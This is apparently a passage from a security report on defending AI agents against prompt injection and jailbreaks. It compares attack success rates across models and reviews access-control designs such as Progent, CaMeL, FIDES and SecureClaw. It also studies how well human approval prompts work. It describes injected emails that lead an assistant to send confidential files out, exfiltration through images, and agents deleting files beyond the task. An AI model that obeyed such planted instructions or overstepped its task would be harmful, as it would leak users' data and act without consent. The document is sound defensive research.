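Gray Swan has continued to run the competition, and developers test new models on attacks collected from it. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios, choosing ones that worked on many models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks from two rounds. Both developers report the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

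| Model | Reported by | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 1,130 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | 8.5% |

The table shows large improvements between successive models from the same company. It doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra, since even GPT-5.6 Sol has two different rates for the same number of attempts. Those rates differ because the attack sets did, and perhaps the safeguards too.

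A success rate is even harder to interpret without the number of attempts. On Anthropic's set, a single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the documents that four developers had published by spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how the success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's September card now shows that increase too.

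Gray Swan also publishes its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Whatever the theoretical limits, switching models can greatly change a company's exposure.

Astra also improved on its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests, where the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red for this test. The results on Gray Swan's attacks are better evidence because people outside OpenAI wrote them.

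The most impressive result comes from Anthropic's browser test, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios. With auto mode, no attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this as a possible solution. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), more modestly calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

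Cherny's description is easier to defend. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero successful attacks would be consistent with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of scenarios (the upper 95% confidence limit). Anthropic also built the test and allowed only ten attempts per scenario. In its coding test, which allowed 200 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking in 4 of 40 scenarios with the probes on, compared with 13 without them.

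A test also becomes less useful once models consistently do well on it. Anthropic has retired a benchmark named after the Agent Red Teaming challenge because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes that challenge, which tested 22 models in March and April 2025. Gray Swan's newer arena had six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anyone citing a result from it should therefore give the round as well as the number of attempts.

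### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

In tests, the attack success rate usually rises more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one, ten and 100 attempts in a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. The table compares the measured rates with those expected from the one-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

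| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic's set) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates how many scenarios attackers will break because some scenarios are far easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attackers had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, about 15 in total. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have broken about nine scenarios. They broke only one, where about one attempt in 13 succeeded.

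Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better on later attempts. One who finds a text that works on a popular model can send it to thousands of users, so many attacks may succeed at once. Monitoring makes later attempts less likely to succeed if the company notices failed ones and blocks the sender.

Layered defences have the same problem. If two classifiers each missed 5% of attacks independently, only 0.25% would get past both. Anthropic says that an attack must defeat its probes and its tool-call classifier independently, because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. That separation makes shared failures less likely, but it doesn't rule out an attack whose text and resulting action both look harmless.

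The red team in finding A ran one email 50 times in the same set-up, so its runs were probably close to independent. If a better model reduced the rate from 24% to 0.2%, an attacker would need about 350 independent attempts for an even chance of success, up from three. That improvement would be valuable and might discourage attackers who could be caught. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and an attacker who succeeded could still take any file the user can open. The company should choose the more resistant model and still restrict what the assistant can send.

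### Why finding B is different

Access rules can do little about finding B, the jailbreak, because the harmful text goes to the user who asked for it. Stopping it requires judging what the text means, so the defense depends mostly on the model's training and on output filters, which are classifiers that check a response before the user sees it.

Ranking instructions by priority solves only part of the problem. *IH-Benchmark* treats a jailbreak as a hierarchy failure when it makes the model act against a higher-priority instruction, such as when a user overrides a rule in the system prompt. But if no instruction mentions the subject, the model has to recognise the danger from what it learned in training.

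OpenAI tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without production safeguards such as classifiers. It says those safeguards make jailbreaking much more difficult. Half the prompts in its fixed tests come from an attacking model that OpenAI kept out of training, to check whether Astra also resists unfamiliar attacks. In a separate multi-turn test, Astra passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in every attempt. This standard suits finding B, because a user who wants forbidden instructions needs only one complete answer.

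iAfrica reports that, in Gray Swan's tracker, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure. Ordinary software can help by limiting repeated requests, suspending accounts or restricting a dangerous capability to approved users, but these controls cannot detect whether a particular answer is harmful.

A filter that blocks every mention of a dangerous subject would stop many jailbreaks, but it would also stop a nurse from asking which dose of a medicine is toxic. The retest for finding B therefore needs harmless requests on the same subject as the jailbreak, and the red team should report how many of them the filter blocks.

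## Experiments on access control and tool authorisation

If developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions from an untrusted source, they have to limit the damage when it follows them. Saltzer and Schroeder set out two relevant principles in 1975. One is least privilege, and the other is complete mediation, which requires a check on every access.

For an agent, the natural place for the check is between the model and its tools. The model proposes a call, separate software compares the call with a policy, and only that software can carry it out. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, stress the last condition, because a hijacked agent that can reach the mail server by another path can skip a filter on its tool calls. The office assistant in finding A already sends every call through ordinary software that could make this check, but the company has no policy for it to enforce.

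### OWASP's three causes of excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry that became LLM03 in 2026, lists three root causes of damaging actions by an agent: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Each calls for different controls.

| Cause | OWASP's example | Controls | In finding A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | An agent can fetch web pages although its job doesn't require it | Removing tools, or offering only those the task needs | The assistant can send mail while summarising |
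| Permissions | A tool for reading one user's documents logs in with an account that can open everyone's | Narrower credentials, rules on arguments, labels on data, sandboxes | `send_email` accepts any recipient and any file |
| Autonomy | A tool deletes documents without asking the user | Human approval, limits on risky combinations | Nobody confirms the message |

OWASP applies the entry regardless of why the model misbehaves, so the same controls also limit the harm from ordinary mistakes, such as an assistant misreading a request and emailing the wrong file.

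### What AgentDojo measures

Most experiments on these controls use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. It simulates a bank, a travel service, the chat service Slack, and an office workspace with mail, calendar and files. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and plants the attacker's instructions in something a tool returns. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) points out that none of AgentDojo's tools is malicious. The attacker misuses tools that users also need, as in finding A. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), the benchmark uses the tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment to determine whether an attack succeeded.

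AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate. An agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so these figures don't add up to 100%.

Two papers that cite AgentDojo may report results from different tests. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs of tasks in version 1.2.1, while Ma and Schmid used 629. The underlying models differ too, so figures from separate papers don't give a precise ranking of the systems.

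### Removing tools and narrowing credentials

The simplest control is a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and picks the tools needed for it, and the software withholds the rest. The attacker can't influence the choice because the agent hasn't yet read any outside text. If the user asks only for a mail summary, a good filter leaves out `send_email`, and the attack in finding A fails.

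*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for AgentDojo's built-in defences from published logs of GPT-4o on 76 tasks. With the tool filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks, about the same as 67.1% without any defence. With a classifier that looked for injected text, 7.9% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 42.1% of tasks.

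A filter can only remove whole tools, however. If the user wants to send one message, the attacker also gets `send_email`, with any recipient.

With narrower credentials, the mail server enforces the limit. The software requests a token that covers only this user and this task, and the server refuses any request outside that scope. Limiting the token to the user would fix OWASP's example of a document tool that can read every user's files, but it wouldn't help with finding A, where the attacker exploits the user's own rights. The token also has to be limited to the task, so an assistant that summarises mail gets one that can read mail but not send it.

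*aiAuthZ* (2026) tests a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and authorises tool calls by identity. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 pairs of tasks per condition, no attack succeeded against either of two 2026 models, with or without the gateway. The gateway did stop seven calls that the models made at the attacker's direction. Twenty pairs are too few to establish safety, since zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A strict list of permitted payees also cut completed tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee.

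### Progent's rules on arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name whose policies consist of rules that name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. For example, a policy can permit `send_email` for one recipient and block it for all others. Ordinary code compares each call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

The paper's main example resembles finding A. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

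1. A language model reads the request and writes a first policy, which permits only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes a wider policy that includes the tools for this, and the change needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that account. This change takes effect automatically.
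4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model is fooled and proposes to allow `send_email`, the approver can refuse. The software then blocks the call, and the agent continues with the user's task.

A change from policy P to policy P′ is automatic only when P′ allows no call that P blocked (formally, A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows). A solver, a program that settles logical questions, checks this condition. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, whatever the model proposes.

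With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which includes malicious tools, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks on both benchmarks as it did without Progent.

These results are weak evidence about the guarantee, because in the main experiments every expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. The 1.0% rate mostly measures how well GPT-4o writes policies. A policy written from the user's request and never changed already brought the rate down to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from deciding what to allow before reading anything untrusted. *Least-Privilege Auditing* reaches a similar conclusion, with limits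 on arguments and order adding a few points.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The design also adds a model call to write the first policy, another after each tool call to decide whether the policy needs updating, and another to write any update. Shi and colleagues give no figure for the extra time or expense.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

Progent's agent reads untrusted text and may then change its plan. CaMeL, a 2025 design, fixes the plan first. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe it as a refinement of Willison's "dual-LLM pattern", which splits the work between two models:

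1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It never reads emails or web pages.
2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, a quarantined model extracts it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks a policy before each sensitive call.

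In finding A, the program would fetch the mail, pass it to the quarantined model and display the summary. It would contain no call to `send_email`, and the stranger's email could not add one.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which planned branch the program takes but can't create new branches. It can still corrupt the arguments to tool calls. Suppose the user says "send the budget to the address in the supplier's email". The plan correctly includes `send_email`, but whoever wrote the supplier's email chooses where the budget goes. CaMeL therefore also needs policies on data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that these policies check where the data in each call came from, so a policy could refuse an address that came from an outsider.

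Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, credit CaMeL with near-zero attack success and high task completion on AgentDojo, but Garby and colleagues report that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. A reader who sees a good completion rate for CaMeL should find out whether the checks were on.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested CaMeL on recorded runs of seven simulated agents. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, with a utility score of 31.0%. It completed no tasks for the three agents that handled shopping, software projects and everyday errands, because its planner couldn't fully plan such open-ended tasks in advance.

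Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. Some information about a secret can leak through the branch a program takes, or through repeated retries that reveal whether the policy blocked an attempt. CaMeL's guarantee covers only what it tracks, so they don't attribute these gaps to carelessness. Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents with machine-checked proofs of its security properties. They used it to build an agent called RANDORI and tested it in AgentDojo's banking environment, where attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off.

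### FIDES and labels on data

FIDES, a Microsoft design from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent plan as it goes but attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either was, and its readers are the people allowed to read both:

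```
readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

FIDES then lets the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and send data only to people on the list of readers.

In finding A, the stranger's email is untrusted, and its readers are the stranger and the user. Suppose the confidential file's readers are the user and a colleague, Priya. Once the model has read both, its context is untrusted and the user is its only permitted reader. The call to `send_email` breaks both rules, so the software would block it even if somebody had mislabelled the email as trusted. The software would also block a harmless message to Priya, because she wasn't a recipient of the stranger's email.

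With an ordinary agent, a single untrusted email would restrict everything that follows. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or ask an isolated model to summarise the text. FIDES can also limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to pass instructions through it, but the experiments didn't use this feature.

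Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo. After removing misjudged cases, they counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. A basic agent with the same checks also allowed none, so the security comes from the checks. The hidden variables are meant to keep the agent useful. The next table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

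| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same checks. Its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. A stronger model improves the results. With OpenAI's o1, the lead over the basic planner grew to 16%, and completion in the travel environment rose from 41% to 68%, because o1 was better at working with variables.

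Many of the failures were intended. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. No model, however capable, could complete those tasks under that policy.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads a user's mail and sends replies, much like the office assistant. The rule, as reposted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The properties are:

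- processing untrustworthy inputs
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing state or communicating externally

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

To apply the rule, a developer notes which properties each tool and data source brings to the session, then removes one of those properties. The rule is close to Willison's earlier warning about data theft, but it also covers changes of state, so it applies when an attacker tricks an agent into deleting files.

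The accompanying diagram labels every pair of properties "safe", which overstates their safety. An agent with no private data could still post an attacker's false statement on the company's website, and an agent that can't communicate with the outside could still give its user a false summary. The rule's text is more careful, with the stated aim of avoiding only "the highest impact consequences". Another weakness is that the rule covers only one session at a time. If the assistant saves a note about a stranger's email, the note could carry untrusted text into a later session that is assumed to contain none.

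### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network addresses. The operator starts the agent's tools inside it, exposes only the folders they need and lists the servers they may contact. The operating system blocks all other access, regardless of the model's output.

Sophos reports that OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE investigated, can run each session's tool calls in a separate container. Users have to turn this on, and OpenClaw's documentation says it is "not a perfect security boundary". Another product, nono, has the operating system's kernel enforce an access allowlist from launch and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory.

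Sandboxes are a good match for flaws like Langroid's, where an attacker gets code to run on a server. They help less with finding A, because an assistant that sends mail has to be able to reach the mail server. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that in a sandbox that permits email, an injected prompt can send data out in a plausible message. EchoLeak's finders got around a list of permitted destinations in a similar way.

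### Newer designs from 2026

SecureClaw checks an agent's actions and limits what the agent can read. When the agent opens an invoice, a gateway stores it and returns a reference ID with a short summary, such as "vendor A, amount $4.2k, due Friday". The agent can pass the ID to a tool but can't use it to open the invoice. This is close to Hardy's capability, since holding the reference is what permits its use.

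To send the invoice, the agent proposes a request ρ. The gateway adds the user's identity and the session, writes the request in a fixed form and computes a digest:

```
h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ))
```

The policy engine approves a digest of the request, computed with a key that only the trusted components know. A separate executor recomputes the digest before sending anything. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the digests no longer match and the executor refuses to send the request.

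With GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 0.64%, or about four of 629 pairs. Task completion fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. It may fall further on tasks that depend on detail, since the summaries keep at most eight items from a list and 512 characters of any text field.

Ma and Schmid also tested whether checking actions is enough. Another system, Faramesh, stopped every attack on ASB. But on AgentLeak, a benchmark for private data that escapes through an agent's replies and internal messages, data leaked in 93.95% of cases with or without Faramesh. With SecureClaw, the rate was 3.23%. A company whose agents share memory or pass messages to each other therefore needs to control what they read as well as what they send.

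*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to control where data may flow. TACIT completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL without dividing the work between a planner and an executor. AgentDojo counted one attack as a success because the agent's reply contained the name of hotel B, which an injected review had recommended. The agent had quoted the review but booked hotel A, as the user asked.

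| System | Test and model | Attacks that succeed, without → with | Tasks completed without an attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Reported as maintained |
| CaMeL | *Agent-Sentry*'s recorded runs | 0.7% with | 31.0% with |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 cases | 84.3% → 50.0% |
| SecureClaw | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 31.5% → 0.6% | 70.1% → 60.8% |

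All four systems stop nearly every attack in these tests, so the more useful comparison is how much work the agent can still do.

### Whether AgentDojo still tells systems apart

AgentDojo still shows differences between defences on older models. In Ma and Schmid's experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 31.48% with no defence, 15.26% with IPIGuard and 0.64% with SecureClaw.

The attack success rate is less informative with newer models, since *aiAuthZ* measured a rate of zero even without a defence, which leaves nothing for a defence to improve. A rate of zero can also be misleading. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent had often postponed vaguely specified payments altogether. The experiments therefore used a prompt that told it not to ask for clarification.

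The scoring also has faults. Costa et al. and Shi et al. both found that AgentDojo counted some attacks as successful even though the software had blocked the tool call, and both corrected the results by hand. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example where the attacker's text replaces the bill the user wants to pay, so no agent could complete the task. Faults like this cause some of the apparent loss of usefulness under attack.

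AgentDojo's tasks are also unusually easy to protect. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence that holds the agent to its first plan looks better than it would in an office. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require replanning, and they take about seven steps each instead of three or four. AgentDyn also includes helpful instructions in the environment, such as a checkout page with a notice to log in first. Almost all of the ten defences tested were either insecure or blocked too much legitimate work. With CaMeL and the tool filter, the agent failed many tasks because these defences depend on the initial plan. With Progent, it failed many because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools.

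Another limitation is that most studies use AgentDojo's fixed attack wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against injections that adapt to the target. PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, but only Progent did the same against adapted attacks. Attacks worked best when the user left the choice of action to the text the agent was reading, as in "do what Priya asks in her email". It is also hardest to write a narrow policy in advance for such requests.

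A good AgentDojo score is now weak evidence that a defence will work in a real office, but a poor score is still informative. A system that fails against old, fixed attacks on simple tasks is unlikely to do better against an attacker who adapts.

### What the guarantees leave out

Each design guarantees something specific, and each relies on people or models to have set it up correctly.

| Design | Guarantee | What has to be right |
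|---|---|---|
| Progent | The agent's permissions don't grow without approval | The first policy and every approval |
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan | The plan and the policies on data |
| FIDES | Data doesn't flow directly to a forbidden place | The labels and the policies |
| SecureClaw | The executor carries out only the exact request that the policy approved | The policy and the list of what counts as sensitive |

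If the policy is wrong, the software will still enforce it every time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls manual policy writing error-prone and warns that hostile text in tool results may lead Progent to loosen its rules when it updates them. Having a person approve the updates protects against this only if that person notices that the rules are looser.

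An attacker can also do harm through actions the policy allows. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that make an agent prefer one legitimate product over another, because the user asked the agent to buy a product. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every permitted action matches what the user meant.

The most general gap is that an attacker can still make the agent deliver false text. An attacker could use an email to make the isolated model in FIDES produce an empty summary, and the agent would deliver it without breaking a rule about tools. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trusted arguments where this matters, but a summary of a stranger's email can't be built from trusted data alone. If the user acts on a false summary, perhaps by paying a fraudulent invoice, the software receives an ordinary request from an authorised person.

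### Repairing finding A

The company can use the three repairs below separately or together.

The first is to remove `send_email` from any session in which the user has only asked for a summary. This inconveniences users very little, because anyone who wants to send an email can say so.

When the user asks to send a message, the software can restrict the recipients to people the user named. Allowing any address inside the company would be simpler, but the attacker could then have the file sent to a large internal mailing list or to a colleague's account that the attacker already controls.

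The remaining repair is to refuse confidential files once the assistant has read untrusted mail. Order matters here. If the user opens a confidential contract and then asks about new mail, the file is already in the context when the stranger's email arrives, so a rule on `search_files` alone would come too late. The software has to keep track of both:

```
when text enters the context:
    if it came from outside the company:   untrusted = true
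    if it came from a confidential file:   confidential = true

search_files:  refuse confidential files if untrusted
send_email:    refuse if untrusted and confidential
               otherwise allow only recipients the user named
```

Both marks have to stay with the text for as long as it exists, including in saved memories. A stranger's email should still count as untrusted after a colleague forwards it.

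| Repair | Mapped entries it answers | What an attacker can still do | A legitimate task that breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `send_email` from summaries | LLM03:2026, AML.T0086 | Falsify the summary | "Summarise my mail and answer anything urgent" |
| Restrict recipients | LLM03:2026, AML.T0086, CWE-441 | Alter the text or attachment of a message to a permitted person | "Reply to everyone who wrote to me today" |
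| Refuse confidential files after untrusted mail | AML.T0053, AML.T0085, LLM02:2026 | Obtain files that nobody marked as confidential | Comparing a customer's email with a confidential contract |

None of these repairs addresses AML.T0051.001 or ASI01, because the email still reaches the model. In the 12 runs where the file left the company, the assistant would probably make the same tool calls and the software would refuse them.

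The repairs protect confidentiality only if the assistant has no other way to send data out, so the company should also block external images, which the EchoLeak attack used to extract data.

The stranger's email can still distort the summary in any case, so some loss of integrity remains. Under CVSS 3.1, a low loss of integrity alone scores 5.3 if the summary request counts as ordinary use and the scope doesn't change. The original theft scores 9.3. The red team should record the distorted summary as a separate finding so that it stays open when the company closes finding A.

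The company should make the first repair in any case, and restrict recipients whenever the assistant can send. The rule on confidential files needs more thought. A law firm's staff may compare clients' emails with confidential contracts all day, and a rule that always blocked this would push them towards a less protected tool. For that task, the firm could let the assistant read both documents and show the user the answer, but block it from sending anything in the same session. The file would stay inside the firm, and users would have to write the reply themselves.

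## Approval, logging and retesting in deployed systems

Some actions, such as emailing an unknown address, are only sometimes legitimate, so a fixed rule doesn't suit them. For these, major agent platforms pause and ask a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that users of Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either confirm a proposed action or take back control and change the action's details before it runs.

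### How carefully people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission prompts. That gap is also weak evidence of carelessness, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

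Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the product and published the data to explain why a classifier would replace the prompts by default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer.

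People did better in two academic studies. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the requests that broke the instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, and people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

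Much of the gap between these results probably comes from how common the bad requests were. They made up half of the requests in one academic study and more than a third in the other, but Anthropic's testers saw only one per session. Planted instructions would be even rarer in an office, so Anthropic's figure is likely to be closer to what would happen in practice. If users of the office assistant rejected the malicious message 13.6% of the time, approval would reduce the success rate in finding A only from 24% to about 21%. Approval would not help with finding B, because there the user wants the forbidden text.

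### Showing people the consequence

Hossain and colleagues also tested what an approval prompt should contain. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

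Each version of the prompt went to 20 people, who together judged 120 bad requests and 120 legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
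| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The results support giving people more information, but it is less clear whether the final statement helps. The adjusted difference between the last two rows was a 7.9-percentage-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People took at least twice as long with the fuller prompts as with the short description, so the fuller prompts are practical only if a company shows few of them.

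### Designs that reduce the number of prompts

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For instance, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows any code in that file to run.

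*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several designs that interrupt the user less often. The last row of this table comes from Yan's study.

| Design | How it saves prompts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always-allow rules | The user approves a type of command once | The rule may cover far more than the user intended |
| Sandbox | Actions inside a confined area need no approval | Someone has to configure the area correctly |
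| Plan approval | The user approves the whole plan at the start | The plan may omit details that matter later |
| Risk screening | Software asks only about risky actions | The screening can miss some of them |
| Standing rules | The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence | People mostly choose "ask" |

In Yan's study, participants who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Most of the unwanted actions that ran did so because a participant approved them when asked. Yan recruited some participants only for this group, so assignment wasn't fully random, but the result gives little reason to expect that writing rules makes people more careful.

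Anthropic's auto mode is a form of risk screening. It allows actions that only read data and edits inside the project, which developers can review later. A fast classifier checks everything else, and a slower one reconsiders what the fast one flags. The classifiers receive the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the emails or web pages the agent has read, so an attacker can't use that content to address them directly. If they block three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

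Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifiers wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as having the user's consent.

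### Approving rare, irreversible actions

The main argument for requiring human approval is that an agent can take an action in a second that may be impossible to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a message. But each unnecessary approval request makes people less likely to read the important ones, which is an argument against asking about every action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this effect and finds that escalating more actions can make a system less safe. This result is based on calculations rather than observations of reviewers.

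Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands late in a session with many prompts, and 17% early on. If software could keep a reviewer at the early rate by showing only a few selected actions, the reviewer would catch more dangerous commands than late in a full session, provided the software selected more than roughly 30% of them (5 ÷ 17). The reviewer would still miss most dangerous commands, so approval shouldn't be the only protection.

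Labelling an action irreversible doesn't guarantee that people will pay attention to it either. In Yan's study, 12 of the 34 people who approved actions one at a time let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete. Where possible, the software should make such actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a recycle bin or holding outgoing mail for a few minutes.

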